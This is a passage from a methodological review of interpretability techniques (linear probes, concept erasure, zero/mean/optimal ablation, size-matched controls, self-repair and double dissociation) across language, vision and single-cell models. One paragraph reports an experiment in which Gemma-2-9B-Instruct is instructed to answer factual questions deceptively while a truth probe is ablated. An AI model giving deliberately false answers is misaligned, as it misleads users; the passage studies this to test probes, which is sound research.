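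Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do its task while preventing a probe from finding the concept. On the contradiction task, this reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation words. The probe's remaining accuracy could not show whether removal had worked. If the concept and the answer agree 80 percent of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80 percent accuracy from the answer alone, even if the network retains no other information about the concept.

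LEACE has the same problem. If profession predicts gender, no method can make gender unpredictable without removing some information about profession. Avoiding this requires data in which the two are uncorrelated. In one version of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so the probe could not use profession to predict gender. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. Their theorems, unlike their experiments, assume neatly separated features.

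### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many researchers project out only one direction and treat the change in accuracy as a test of whether the network needs the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this test is invalid because the property usually remains after the projection. The paper is a single-author preprint from June 2026 with no known replication.

A simple example is a network that stores a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, projecting out the probe's direction leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network also uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it uses the second, its accuracy stays the same, though it may depend entirely on y. The effect on accuracy therefore doesn't show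 whether the network needs y.

The example depends on which direction the probe found. An ordinary probe with weight decay would weight both coordinates equally, and projecting out that direction, (1, 1)/√2, would erase y completely. LEACE would also need to remove only one direction. Jiang's argument is therefore that the direction a probe finds may not be the one whose removal erases the property, not that a property always occupies many directions. A refit check, which trains a new probe on the ablated activations, shows whether the ablation erased the property.

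Jiang ran the check on small networks with four layers and 128 dimensions, trained on three tasks:

- Parity: is the number of ones so far odd or even?
- S₃: what is the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects?
- Dyck: how many brackets are currently open?

The networks included transformers, LSTMs and Mamba models, a newer design that carries a running state along the sequence. For a transformer's first layer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. For a Mamba model's last layer on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Probe accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions the probe used. On Dyck, removing one direction reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, but a probe could still read the property just as well.

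Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The table gives the share of above-chance task accuracy that the networks lost, averaged over four training runs. The last column shows what a new probe could still predict after the full erasure.

| Task and network | Loss at 32 directions: INLP / random (%) | Directions in full erasure | Loss at full erasure: INLP / random (%) | New probe's accuracy (chance level) (%) |
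|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, transformer | 82.9 / 3.8 | 100 | 93.2 / 58.6 | 31.4 (9.1) |
| Dyck, LSTM | 57.1 / 28.1 | 100 | 85.7 / 63.1 | 42.2 (9.1) |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 97.5 / 0.0 | 66 | 97.2 / 0.0 | 51.7 (50) |
| Parity, Mamba | 36.8 / 0.0 | 72 | 46.4 / 0.0 | 51.2 (50) |
| Parity, LSTM | 44.6 / 0.0 | 100 | 96.5 / 0.0 | 85.9 (50) |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 77 | 98.1 / 2.1 | 18.4 (16.7) |

The two Mamba-2 results are the clearest. After the erasure, a new probe performed close to chance and the network lost nearly all of its accuracy, while erasing random subspaces did almost no harm. According to the main text, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percent on Parity and S₃, so researchers would have wrongly concluded that these networks did not need the property. However, an appendix gives losses of 19 and 32 percent for Mamba and the transformer on Parity, apparently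 for the same kind of ablation, so the contrast between the two interventions may be smaller than the main text suggests.

On Dyck, the comparison at 100 directions is hard to interpret because removing 100 random directions out of 128 already destroys much of the network's ability. At 32 directions, the transformer shows a clear difference and the LSTM a weaker one. Researchers comparing networks should therefore remove the same number of directions from each, and also remove random subspaces of that size.

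Some of the other losses don't establish necessity by Jiang's own standard either. The LSTM on Parity lost 96.5 percent of its above-chance accuracy, but a new probe still read parity with 85.9 percent accuracy. The removed directions clearly matter to that network, but it may not have failed because parity was missing, since most of that information was still there.

In one training run of Mamba on Parity, the erasure succeeded, but the network still solved the task. Removing 23 directions brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4 percent. The network may have used a non-linear encoding that the probes could not detect. This is surprising because the ablated layer was the network's last, which left little computation to decode it. One run is not enough to confirm the explanation, and results varied widely across runs, with an average loss for Mamba on Parity of 46 percent and a standard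 deviation of 40.

Jiang repeated the experiment on two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, erasing at most 256 directions. On Parity, this removed 71 percent of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 89 percent of Mamba's, while erasing random subspaces removed 2.4 and 1.3 percent. Only 4 of the 16 runs across both tasks brought a new probe down to chance, so the erasure was incomplete in most runs. On Dyck, erasing random subspaces removed 42 percent of Pythia's above-chance accuracy. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't show how many directions a linear erasure would need to remove in a large language model.

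### Three errors in measurement

Jiang also found three errors that can make an ablation result meaningless before any question about the network arises.

The first comes from standardising activations before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original space means dividing each by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. The activations may then have almost no variation along the resulting direction, so projecting it out changes very little. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction had about the same variance as a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Jiang treats a direction as unsuitable for this test if its variance is less than three times that of a random direction.

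The second error is choosing the layer with the best probe when several layers tie. On Dyck, several layers had perfect accuracy, so the choice depended on the random seed. For the small Mamba, two runs used the third layer, where ablation lowered performance by 12 to 14 percent, and two used the fourth, where it had no effect. Averaging the four runs would make this difference look like variation between networks, when it came from the choice of layer. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best.

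The third mistake is training a probe on one set of activations and ablating another. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the returned stream does not yet include that output, so a researcher who saves only the stream is probing the activations from one block earlier. For Pythia, a standard software library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, while an ablation usually changes them before that step. Jiang had to withdraw a comparison on Pythia's last layer because of this mismatch. Neither mismatch produces an error message.

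### Where reading and use come apart

In both pretrained models on Dyck, the probe worked best in one layer, but removing its direction did the most harm in another. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0 percent, but removing the probe's direction there reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by only 0.7 percent. Four layers earlier, the same kind of removal reduced it by 46 percent. Since removing one direction rarely erases the property, these results show where the model is sensitive to that direction rather than where it depends on the information.

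Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the network's answer. The network bases its answer on the CLS token, which collects information from the image patches. The researchers trained probes to read the count from individual tokens, and copied the activations of the same kinds of tokens between images with different numbers of objects.

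| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

In one experiment, researchers took an object patch from an image with two objects and inserted it in place of the same object in an image with one. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the number of visible objects had not changed. The patch must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image it came from.

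The final-layer result is easy to explain, since object patches can still hold the count after CLS has stopped reading from them. The weak probes in the middle layers are harder to interpret. A probe had to identify one of ten counts, while the patching test in the main example compared only two. A token could carry a rough signal for "more than one" that shifts the answer but doesn't specify the exact number. The probes also had only about 750 training images. The patching results were consistent across 20 pairs of images, but all came from one trained network. Patching can also sometimes change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

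A probe's direction can still affect the output. In Jiang's experiment on Dyck, removing random directions of similar variance did almost no harm, so the damage from removing the probe's direction did not come merely from the lost variance. Hao and Linzen's result is stronger evidence, because reversing the directions for grammatical number in BERT made the model choose the wrong verb form.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar effect for a truth probe in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and projecting it out at layer 20 flipped 18.1 percent of the answers. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the ablation had not simply broken the model.

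Tiwari and colleagues then asked which parts of the direction were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and removed several sets of 16:

| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features important to both the probe and the model's output | 12.1 |
| The 16 features that point most nearly along the probe's direction | 6.8 |
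| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The features closest to the probe's direction had a smaller effect on the answers, even though removing them changed the activations more. Some of them may rarely be active on these statements, which alignment with the probe doesn't take into account. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers. The probe therefore helped find features that the model uses, but its weights alone did not identify them well.

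It is less clear that the direction represents truth to the model. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They interpret the ablation as removing evidence for "True". But it set the features to zero rather than to their average values, which could have pushed answers towards "False" whatever the statement. Repeating the experiment with average values would help separate the two explanations.

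The 18.1 percent figure also doesn't measure how much the model depends on truth. Truth may still have been readable along other directions after the one projection, and if so, the model could depend on it more. The random control removed 16 features rather than another direction with an equally large effect on the activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 18.1 percent is specific to truth. The preprint's main experiments cover one layer of one model and have no known replication.

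## Experiments that remove a component and compare the damage with a control

Erasing a direction leaves most of an activation in place, but many ablation experiments replace the whole output of a neuron, an attention head or a layer. If the network then does worse, it may have lost information it needed. The damage also depends on what the researcher put in the component's place, how sensitive the network is to changes at that point, and what the remaining components do afterwards.

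### Lost information and unfamiliar values

Suppose a neuron's output has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Any information it carries about the input is in the small variations around 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes those variations, but it also shifts the output by 50 standard deviations, to a value that later layers have never received. If the network then fails, either change could be the cause. Setting the neuron to 5 removes the same information with a typical shift of only 0.1. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behaved like this neuron. Zeroing them ruined the model, but setting them to their averages had almost no effect.

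The mean can also be a value that the neuron never outputs. Suppose a second neuron z always outputs +1 or -1, equally often, so its mean is 0. If the next layer computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(-z), the result is 1 in both cases, and the network may use it as a constant. Mean ablation changes that constant to 0, which could hurt performance even on tasks where the sign of z is irrelevant.

| Replacement | Neuron with mean 5 | Neuron that is +1 or -1 |
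|---|---|---|
| Zero | Shift of about 5, to a value that never occurs | Shift of 1, to a value that never occurs |
| Mean | Typical shift of 0.1 | Shift of 1, to a value that never occurs |
| Resample | Typical shift of 0.14 | Shift of 0 or 2, always to a familiar value |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss, probably near 5 | The constant with the lowest loss, which need not be 0 |

Resampling replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, so the inserted value is always one the component can produce. But the original and the replacement vary independently, so the root-mean-square shift is √2 times as large as under mean ablation. The replacement may also conflict with the information other components carry about the current input.

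### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component said about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state it never met in training. Their method tries to measure deletion alone by choosing the least harmful constant:

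a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss. The damage is the expected loss at a*, so it measures the departure from the model's own predictions and not from the correct answers. They start from the component's mean and search for a* by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than that of the best constant in it. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation each remove all the information the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

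The experiment used GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". The reference method patched in activations from prompts with different random names and little else changed. The table covers attention heads and MLP layers.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage, median component (%) | Rank correlation with the reference |
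|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation was therefore avoidable. Optimal ablation had to give the lowest figure because it chooses the replacement that does the least damage, but the gap could have been smaller. The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important, and zero ablation agreed least with the reference.

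Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because every possible constant may pass misleading information to later layers to some degree, as with the neuron that is always +1 or -1. The best constant also depends on the task's prompts, and researchers have to search for it separately for each component.

### When the replacement changes the conclusion

In an informal 2026 experiment, replacing an attention head's output with zero had the opposite effect from replacing it with its mean. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing the output of one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57 percent, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its mean raised the activity by 7 percent.

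The mean-ablation result removes the evidence for a simple connection between one head and one feature. The head may still matter, because several heads might each contribute a little or compensate for one another. The two methods don't always disagree. When the experimenter removed another head, a different feature fell by about 30 percent under both. The experiment covered one layer of one model, did not include resampling, and has no known replication.

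Zero and mean ablation agreed more closely in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that selected five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their importance to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance by 40.6 percent, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3 percent. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent, so neither unfamiliar values nor the loss of any five heads explains most of the damage. *Beyond Importance* (2026), also a preprint, found that GPT-2 small's first MLP layer ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from other inputs.

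Agreement between ablation methods is less informative when their replacement values are almost the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most relevant to grammatical tasks. Across five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Mean activations in those models were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods made nearly the same change. In GPT-2, where means often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with their overall mean was almost equivalent to zeroing them, because the mean was tiny.

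The grammar experiment also included a control that weakens its main result. Mean-ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88 percent on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 percent. A large part of the damage therefore came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones, and trying other replacement values would not have shown this.

### Perturbations of the same size

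Random components are an imperfect control because removing them may change the activations by a different amount than removing the component under study. Kousar and Zia (2026) matched the size of the change exactly in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. The preprint uses all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

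Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the vector d = x̄ - x to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order. If d were (3, 0, -1), for example, the control might add (-1, 3, 0). The two vectors have the same length and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They used the same shuffle for every image and averaged the results of ten shuffles. The content effect is

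C = accuracy with the shuffled change - accuracy with the real ablation

in percentage points, so a positive value means that the real ablation did more harm.

In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was -0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from -0.044 to +0.016. Before the main runs, Kousar and Zia decided to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent.

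A block's high rank in a standard ablation analysis can be poor evidence about what the block computes. Removing one attention block did 1.13 points of damage, more than removing any other block, but the shuffled change used as a control did 1.29 points of damage at the same place. The ablation also made a larger change there than at any other block, and the network was sensitive to changes in general at that point.

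Kousar and Zia also ran their test on DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, to check that the test could detect content at all. Real ablations of this model did up to 4.2 points more damage than the controls. The largest difference was in the opposite direction, in the first layer, where the shuffled change did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation did 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small, so the control may be unusually harmful. A second control avoids this by leaving every value in its coordinate and reversing the signs of a random half. It gave the same overall result for MambaVision-T.

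Kousar and Zia caution against concluding that MambaVision's blocks have no specific role. A block whose removal costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. They therefore also compared the content effects with the damage:

R = √(Σ max(C_b² - v_b, 0) / Σ d_b²)

where C_b is the content effect of block b, v_b is the part of C_b² expected from sampling noise, and d_b here is the accuracy lost when the block is removed. R is 0 if the controls reproduce all the damage and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

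| Model | Average damage per block (points) | R |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T (attention only) | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small (attention only) | 2.10 | 0.91 |

Content mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, relative to the damage. The narrow interval for the average content effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Swin-T's average was only +0.07 points, even though eight of its 12 blocks had significant effects, six positive and two negative.

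The result also depends on the measure of damage. Almost every block in MambaVision-T differed from its control in the log-probability of the correct class, though by at most about 0.1 nats. The rank of the correct class hardly differed, which suggests that the differences were mostly in confidence. One shuffle is also not enough for a reliable estimate. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, while ten gave an average of 0.32.

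The shuffled control matches the size and location of the change but not its direction. Later layers may be especially sensitive to the directions in which a block normally writes, and the measured content effect would include that sensitivity. A positive content effect therefore shows that the direction matters, but not which information the block supplies. The preprint has no known replication.

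### Important components that do little damage

An ablation can also do little damage to a network that normally relies on the component, because later components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which might be expected to produce such redundancy.

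They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's current top token. If an ablation removes some of the support for that token, these layers lower its score by less, which offsets part of the drop.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding from whole layers to single heads, and from factual recall to ordinary training text. They resampled each head's output on the 2 percent of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied between heads.

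They attributed part of it to normalisation. Before a transformer reads its prediction from the residual stream, it rescales the stream to a standard size. If removing a head makes the stream's vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. They attributed another part to a few neurons that normally oppose the head, and they thought it unlikely that a single explanation would cover everything.

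Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components follow the same rule after an ablation as they do in the intact network, rather than reacting to the ablation. Suppose a component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the first adds. The intact score is 4 - 2 = 2. After the first component is ablated, the score is 0 - 0 = 0, so the damage is 2, even though the component contributed 4 directly. The missing 2 looks like repair by a backup component, but it arises because the later component no longer subtracts 2.

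Their experiment used true and false versions of the same statement and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 percent of the effect on the choice between "True" and "False". Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values and measured how the contributions of later components changed. They express each setting v as a dose:

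λ = 2(m - v)/Δ

where m is the average of the neuron's values on the two versions, and Δ is its value on the other version minus its value on the current one. The dose is 1 for the neuron's normal value, 0 for the midpoint, and -1 for its value on the other version.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of -5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one, which in both cases is five times the normal signal for "False". Zero ablation would then insert a strong signal for "False" instead of removing information.

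Between doses of -1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron, and a negative slope γ means the component opposes the neuron's signal. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. A backup that switched on only after the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation examined.

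This is good evidence for standing opposition on this task, though a smooth curve could fit the data as well as a line. The components were chosen for the words they promote or suppress, so the 52 negative slopes don't show how common opposition is in the models as a whole. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The preprint dates from October 2026 and has no known replication.

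A small effect means different things under the two accounts. With standing opposition, ablation correctly measures the component's net effect, which is smaller than its direct contribution. With a true backup, the network may not need the component, even if that component normally performs the function.

### Removing several components together

Redundancy can hide a component's importance even without opposition or repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this for a network that sums the contributions of several components. Patching one component changes the sum by the difference between its values on two inputs, while ablating it changes the sum by its value on the current input.

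Suppose two components each contribute -1 on input B and +3 on input A, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. On B the total is -2, so the answer is "no". Patching either component with its value from A raises the total to 2 and changes the answer to "yes". Ablating either one by setting it to 0 raises the total only to -1, so the answer stays "no". A researcher who used patching would conclude that each component controls the answer, while one who used ablation would conclude that neither matters.

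In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one method of selecting attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model found a set that preserved 69.9 percent of the full model's accuracy when every other head was zeroed. But zeroing only the selected heads lowered accuracy by just 5.6 percent. The preprint suggests that redundancy or the removal of interfering heads could explain such results.

One way to find backup components is to remove the main ones first. GPT-2 small has backup heads for indirect object identification that become more active once the main heads are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding them. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each alone gave an AUC of 0.603 to 0.753 (chance is 0.5), depending on the replacement value. Ranking them after removing the main heads gave 0.941 to 0.974. Removing the main heads first helped much more than using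 a better replacement value.

Kousar and Zia found an even larger difference between single and group removal. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy MambaVision-T lost. In the size-matched control, they applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the network.

| Six blocks of one type | Sum of six single removals | All six removed together | All six with shuffled changes |
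|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Across the three sizes of MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone. Accuracy falls only when the top-ranked class changes, so several small disturbances could together do disproportionate damage even if the blocks were not redundant. In the control, which used shuffled changes, the combined damage was also larger than the sum of the single effects, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5.

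Using the same shuffle for every block in a stage matters because changes that point the same way produce a larger total change. Two vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they are aligned, but only about 1.4 if they are at right angles. When each block had its own shuffle, the control did only 4.22 points of damage, so removing the attention blocks looked even more damaging by comparison.

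The evidence from pairs of blocks was weaker, because for three of the four pairs with the strongest interaction, shuffled changes with the same alignment compounded about as much as the real ones. The larger loss from removing attention blocks doesn't show that attention matters more than Mamba, because MambaVision always places the attention blocks later in each stage.

### Supposedly relevant heads in a single-cell model

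*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses ablation to test a biological interpretation of attention in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Researchers have used the model's attention from one gene to another as evidence that the first regulates the second.

Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory relationships. The test was to predict which genes change activity when an experimenter suppresses a particular gene. The intact model's AUROC was 0.704.

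| What was removed | Fall in AUROC | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 regulatory heads | 0.0003 | No |
| Top 50 regulatory heads | 0.0021 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 | No |
| MLP in layer 8, chosen at random | 0.0053 | Yes |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 | No |

Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads make no causal contribution to these predictions. The random controls help show that the test can detect damage, but all the effects are tiny. Removing 50 random heads also did less harm than removing 20 random heads, so the comparison depends heavily on which heads the random draw included.

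The zeros may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the removed components come after the attention used for scoring. Removing all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, as did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If every condition was scored from that layer's attention, removing anything after it could not have changed the result. Attention matched the regulatory database best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have come too late to affect the score.

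Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal activations and final output. But a late ablation can change the final output without affecting attention in an earlier layer, so this check doesn't show whether the interventions could affect the measured layer. Removing a component known to affect the measured layer, at the same depth as the regulatory heads, would be a better control. The preprint has one author and no known replication.

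### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers sometimes use interventions to decide where to edit a network, for example to change a fact that a language model has learned. One common method, causal tracing, corrupts the input, restores the original activation at one place at a time, and records where this brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether this method helps to choose a layer to edit. According to Kousar and Zia's summary, they found that the place where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

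A transformer's residual stream may be one reason. If layer 6 supplies a fact, an edit to layer 15 could still change the answer by adding a stronger signal for a different answer. But an edit to layer 6 could fail if other layers also supply the fact. To find where an edit works best, researchers therefore have to compare edits at different layers directly.

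## Measuring damage to unrelated capabilities

If a network gets worse at arithmetic after an ablation, the ablated component may have been doing arithmetic, or the ablation may have made the network worse at everything. Researchers have to test the ablated network on other tasks to tell these apart. Even if the network does as well on them as before, that may be only because they are easier.

### Fragile tasks fail first

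Suppose an arithmetic word problem takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a grammar question takes one. In the intact network, each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, so the network solves 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, of the word problems and 98 percent of the grammar questions. An ablation lowers the success rate of every step to 90 percent, so the network solves 35 percent of the word problems and 90 percent of the grammar questions. Accuracy falls by 47 points on arithmetic and 8 points on grammar, although the ablation damaged every step equally.

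A test can also miss damage. On a multiple-choice test, a network can become much less confident in the right option without losing any points, as long as it still ranks that option first. If the network is already guessing, its accuracy can't fall much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the small language model Gemma-2-2B evaluated true-or-false expressions with 51 percent accuracy, so no ablation could have shown which components it needs for logic.

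Random ablations suggest that real tasks differ in fragility. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by an average of about 1.1 points on four general multiple-choice tests. Random heads have no particular connection to mathematics, so GSM8K is probably the more fragile task, although the drop varied widely between random draws of heads (standard deviation 5.8 points).

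### Double dissociation

Researchers who study brain damage have the same problem. Damage to language regions in the left hemisphere can severely impair language and leave formal reasoning intact. This is a single dissociation, and on its own it could mean that language is easier to disrupt than reasoning. A double dissociation adds a patient with damage elsewhere who has lost formal reasoning but not language.

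The following numbers are invented. They show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each of two components.

| Ablated component (invented data) | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A | -40 | -2 |
| B | -3 | -30 |

The idea that A does general damage and arithmetic is fragile fits the first row but not both rows together. Suppose each ablation does some overall amount of damage s, and accuracy on every task falls as s rises, though faster on some tasks than others. Arithmetic falls more under A than under B, so s must be larger for A. But grammar falls more under B, so s must be larger for B. These conclusions contradict each other, so the two ablations must differ in the kind of damage they do.

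This argument compares each task with itself under two ablations, so differences in difficulty between the tasks don't affect it. The spared task can suffer some harm, but each ablation must harm one of the tasks more than the other ablation does. If B had instead lowered arithmetic by 55 points and grammar by 12, it could simply have caused more of the same general damage.

A double dissociation does not show how the ablations differ. *Compressed Sensing* contains a real example, although the paper does not present it as one. It comes from Llama-3.2-3B and involves MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

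| Removed from Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads selected for mathematics | -40.9 | -1.2 |
| One head in the first layer | -1.3 | -36.7 |

General damage can't explain this pattern, but it doesn't follow that the five heads serve mathematics and the single head serves factual knowledge. Removing the single head lowered accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with a structure very similar to MMLU's, but not on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the score rose by 0.4 points. The paper therefore suggests that such heads may handle a question format.

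### Five heads for mathematics

The best evidence for specificity in *Compressed Sensing*, published at ICML 2026, comes from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. To find the important heads, the researchers removed many random sets of heads, measured GSM8K accuracy each time, and fitted a regression to estimate how much each head contributes. They then removed the five heads with the highest estimates. "General tests" in the table is the average of HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU.

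| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, replaced with zero | -40.6 | -1.0 |
| Five selected heads, replaced with their means | -36.3 | -1.0 |
| Five random heads, replaced with zero | -6.0 | -1.1 |

Ablating the selected heads lowered scores on the general tests about as much as ablating random heads, but it lowered the GSM8K score almost seven times as much. If GSM8K had fallen only because it is fragile, both ablations should have lowered it by similar amounts. The comparison with random heads therefore helps answer the objection about difficulty.

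However, the general tests are all multiple choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, so the selected heads could in principle support long answers instead of mathematics. Two results count against this. Removing the same heads lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of short calculations. Earlier research had also identified two of the heads the method found in this model, and reported that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Testing the model on writing code with the mathematics heads removed would help further, since code also requires long and exact answers, but the paper's results by dataset don't include this test.

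The method did not always find a set of heads that looked specific to the task. Removing the top five heads for hazardous biology knowledge lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. This makes it less likely that the search produces apparent specialisation whatever the task.

But the researchers excluded what they call universal heads, whose removal harms many tasks at once. Removing one of these, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. Without it, the model sometimes repeated a single sentence or produced only punctuation marks. Excluding such heads is reasonable when the aim is to find specialised ones, but it partly explains why the losses on general tests were small. Those small losses therefore don't show that the heads most important for mathematics are usually specific to it.

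Averages can also hide damage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing five heads selected for code lowered performance by 34.9 points on code and by 3.7 points on the general average. Most of the general loss came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, where accuracy fell from 80.4 to 71.3 percent, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.6 points.

### Circuits that are important for every task

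A component can matter much more to a task than random components do and still not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a May 2026 preprint, since revised, tests this for circuits, small sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging versions of the ARC science questions.

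For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every component and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit S consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. The preprint defines consistency as the average share of an example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task's circuit:
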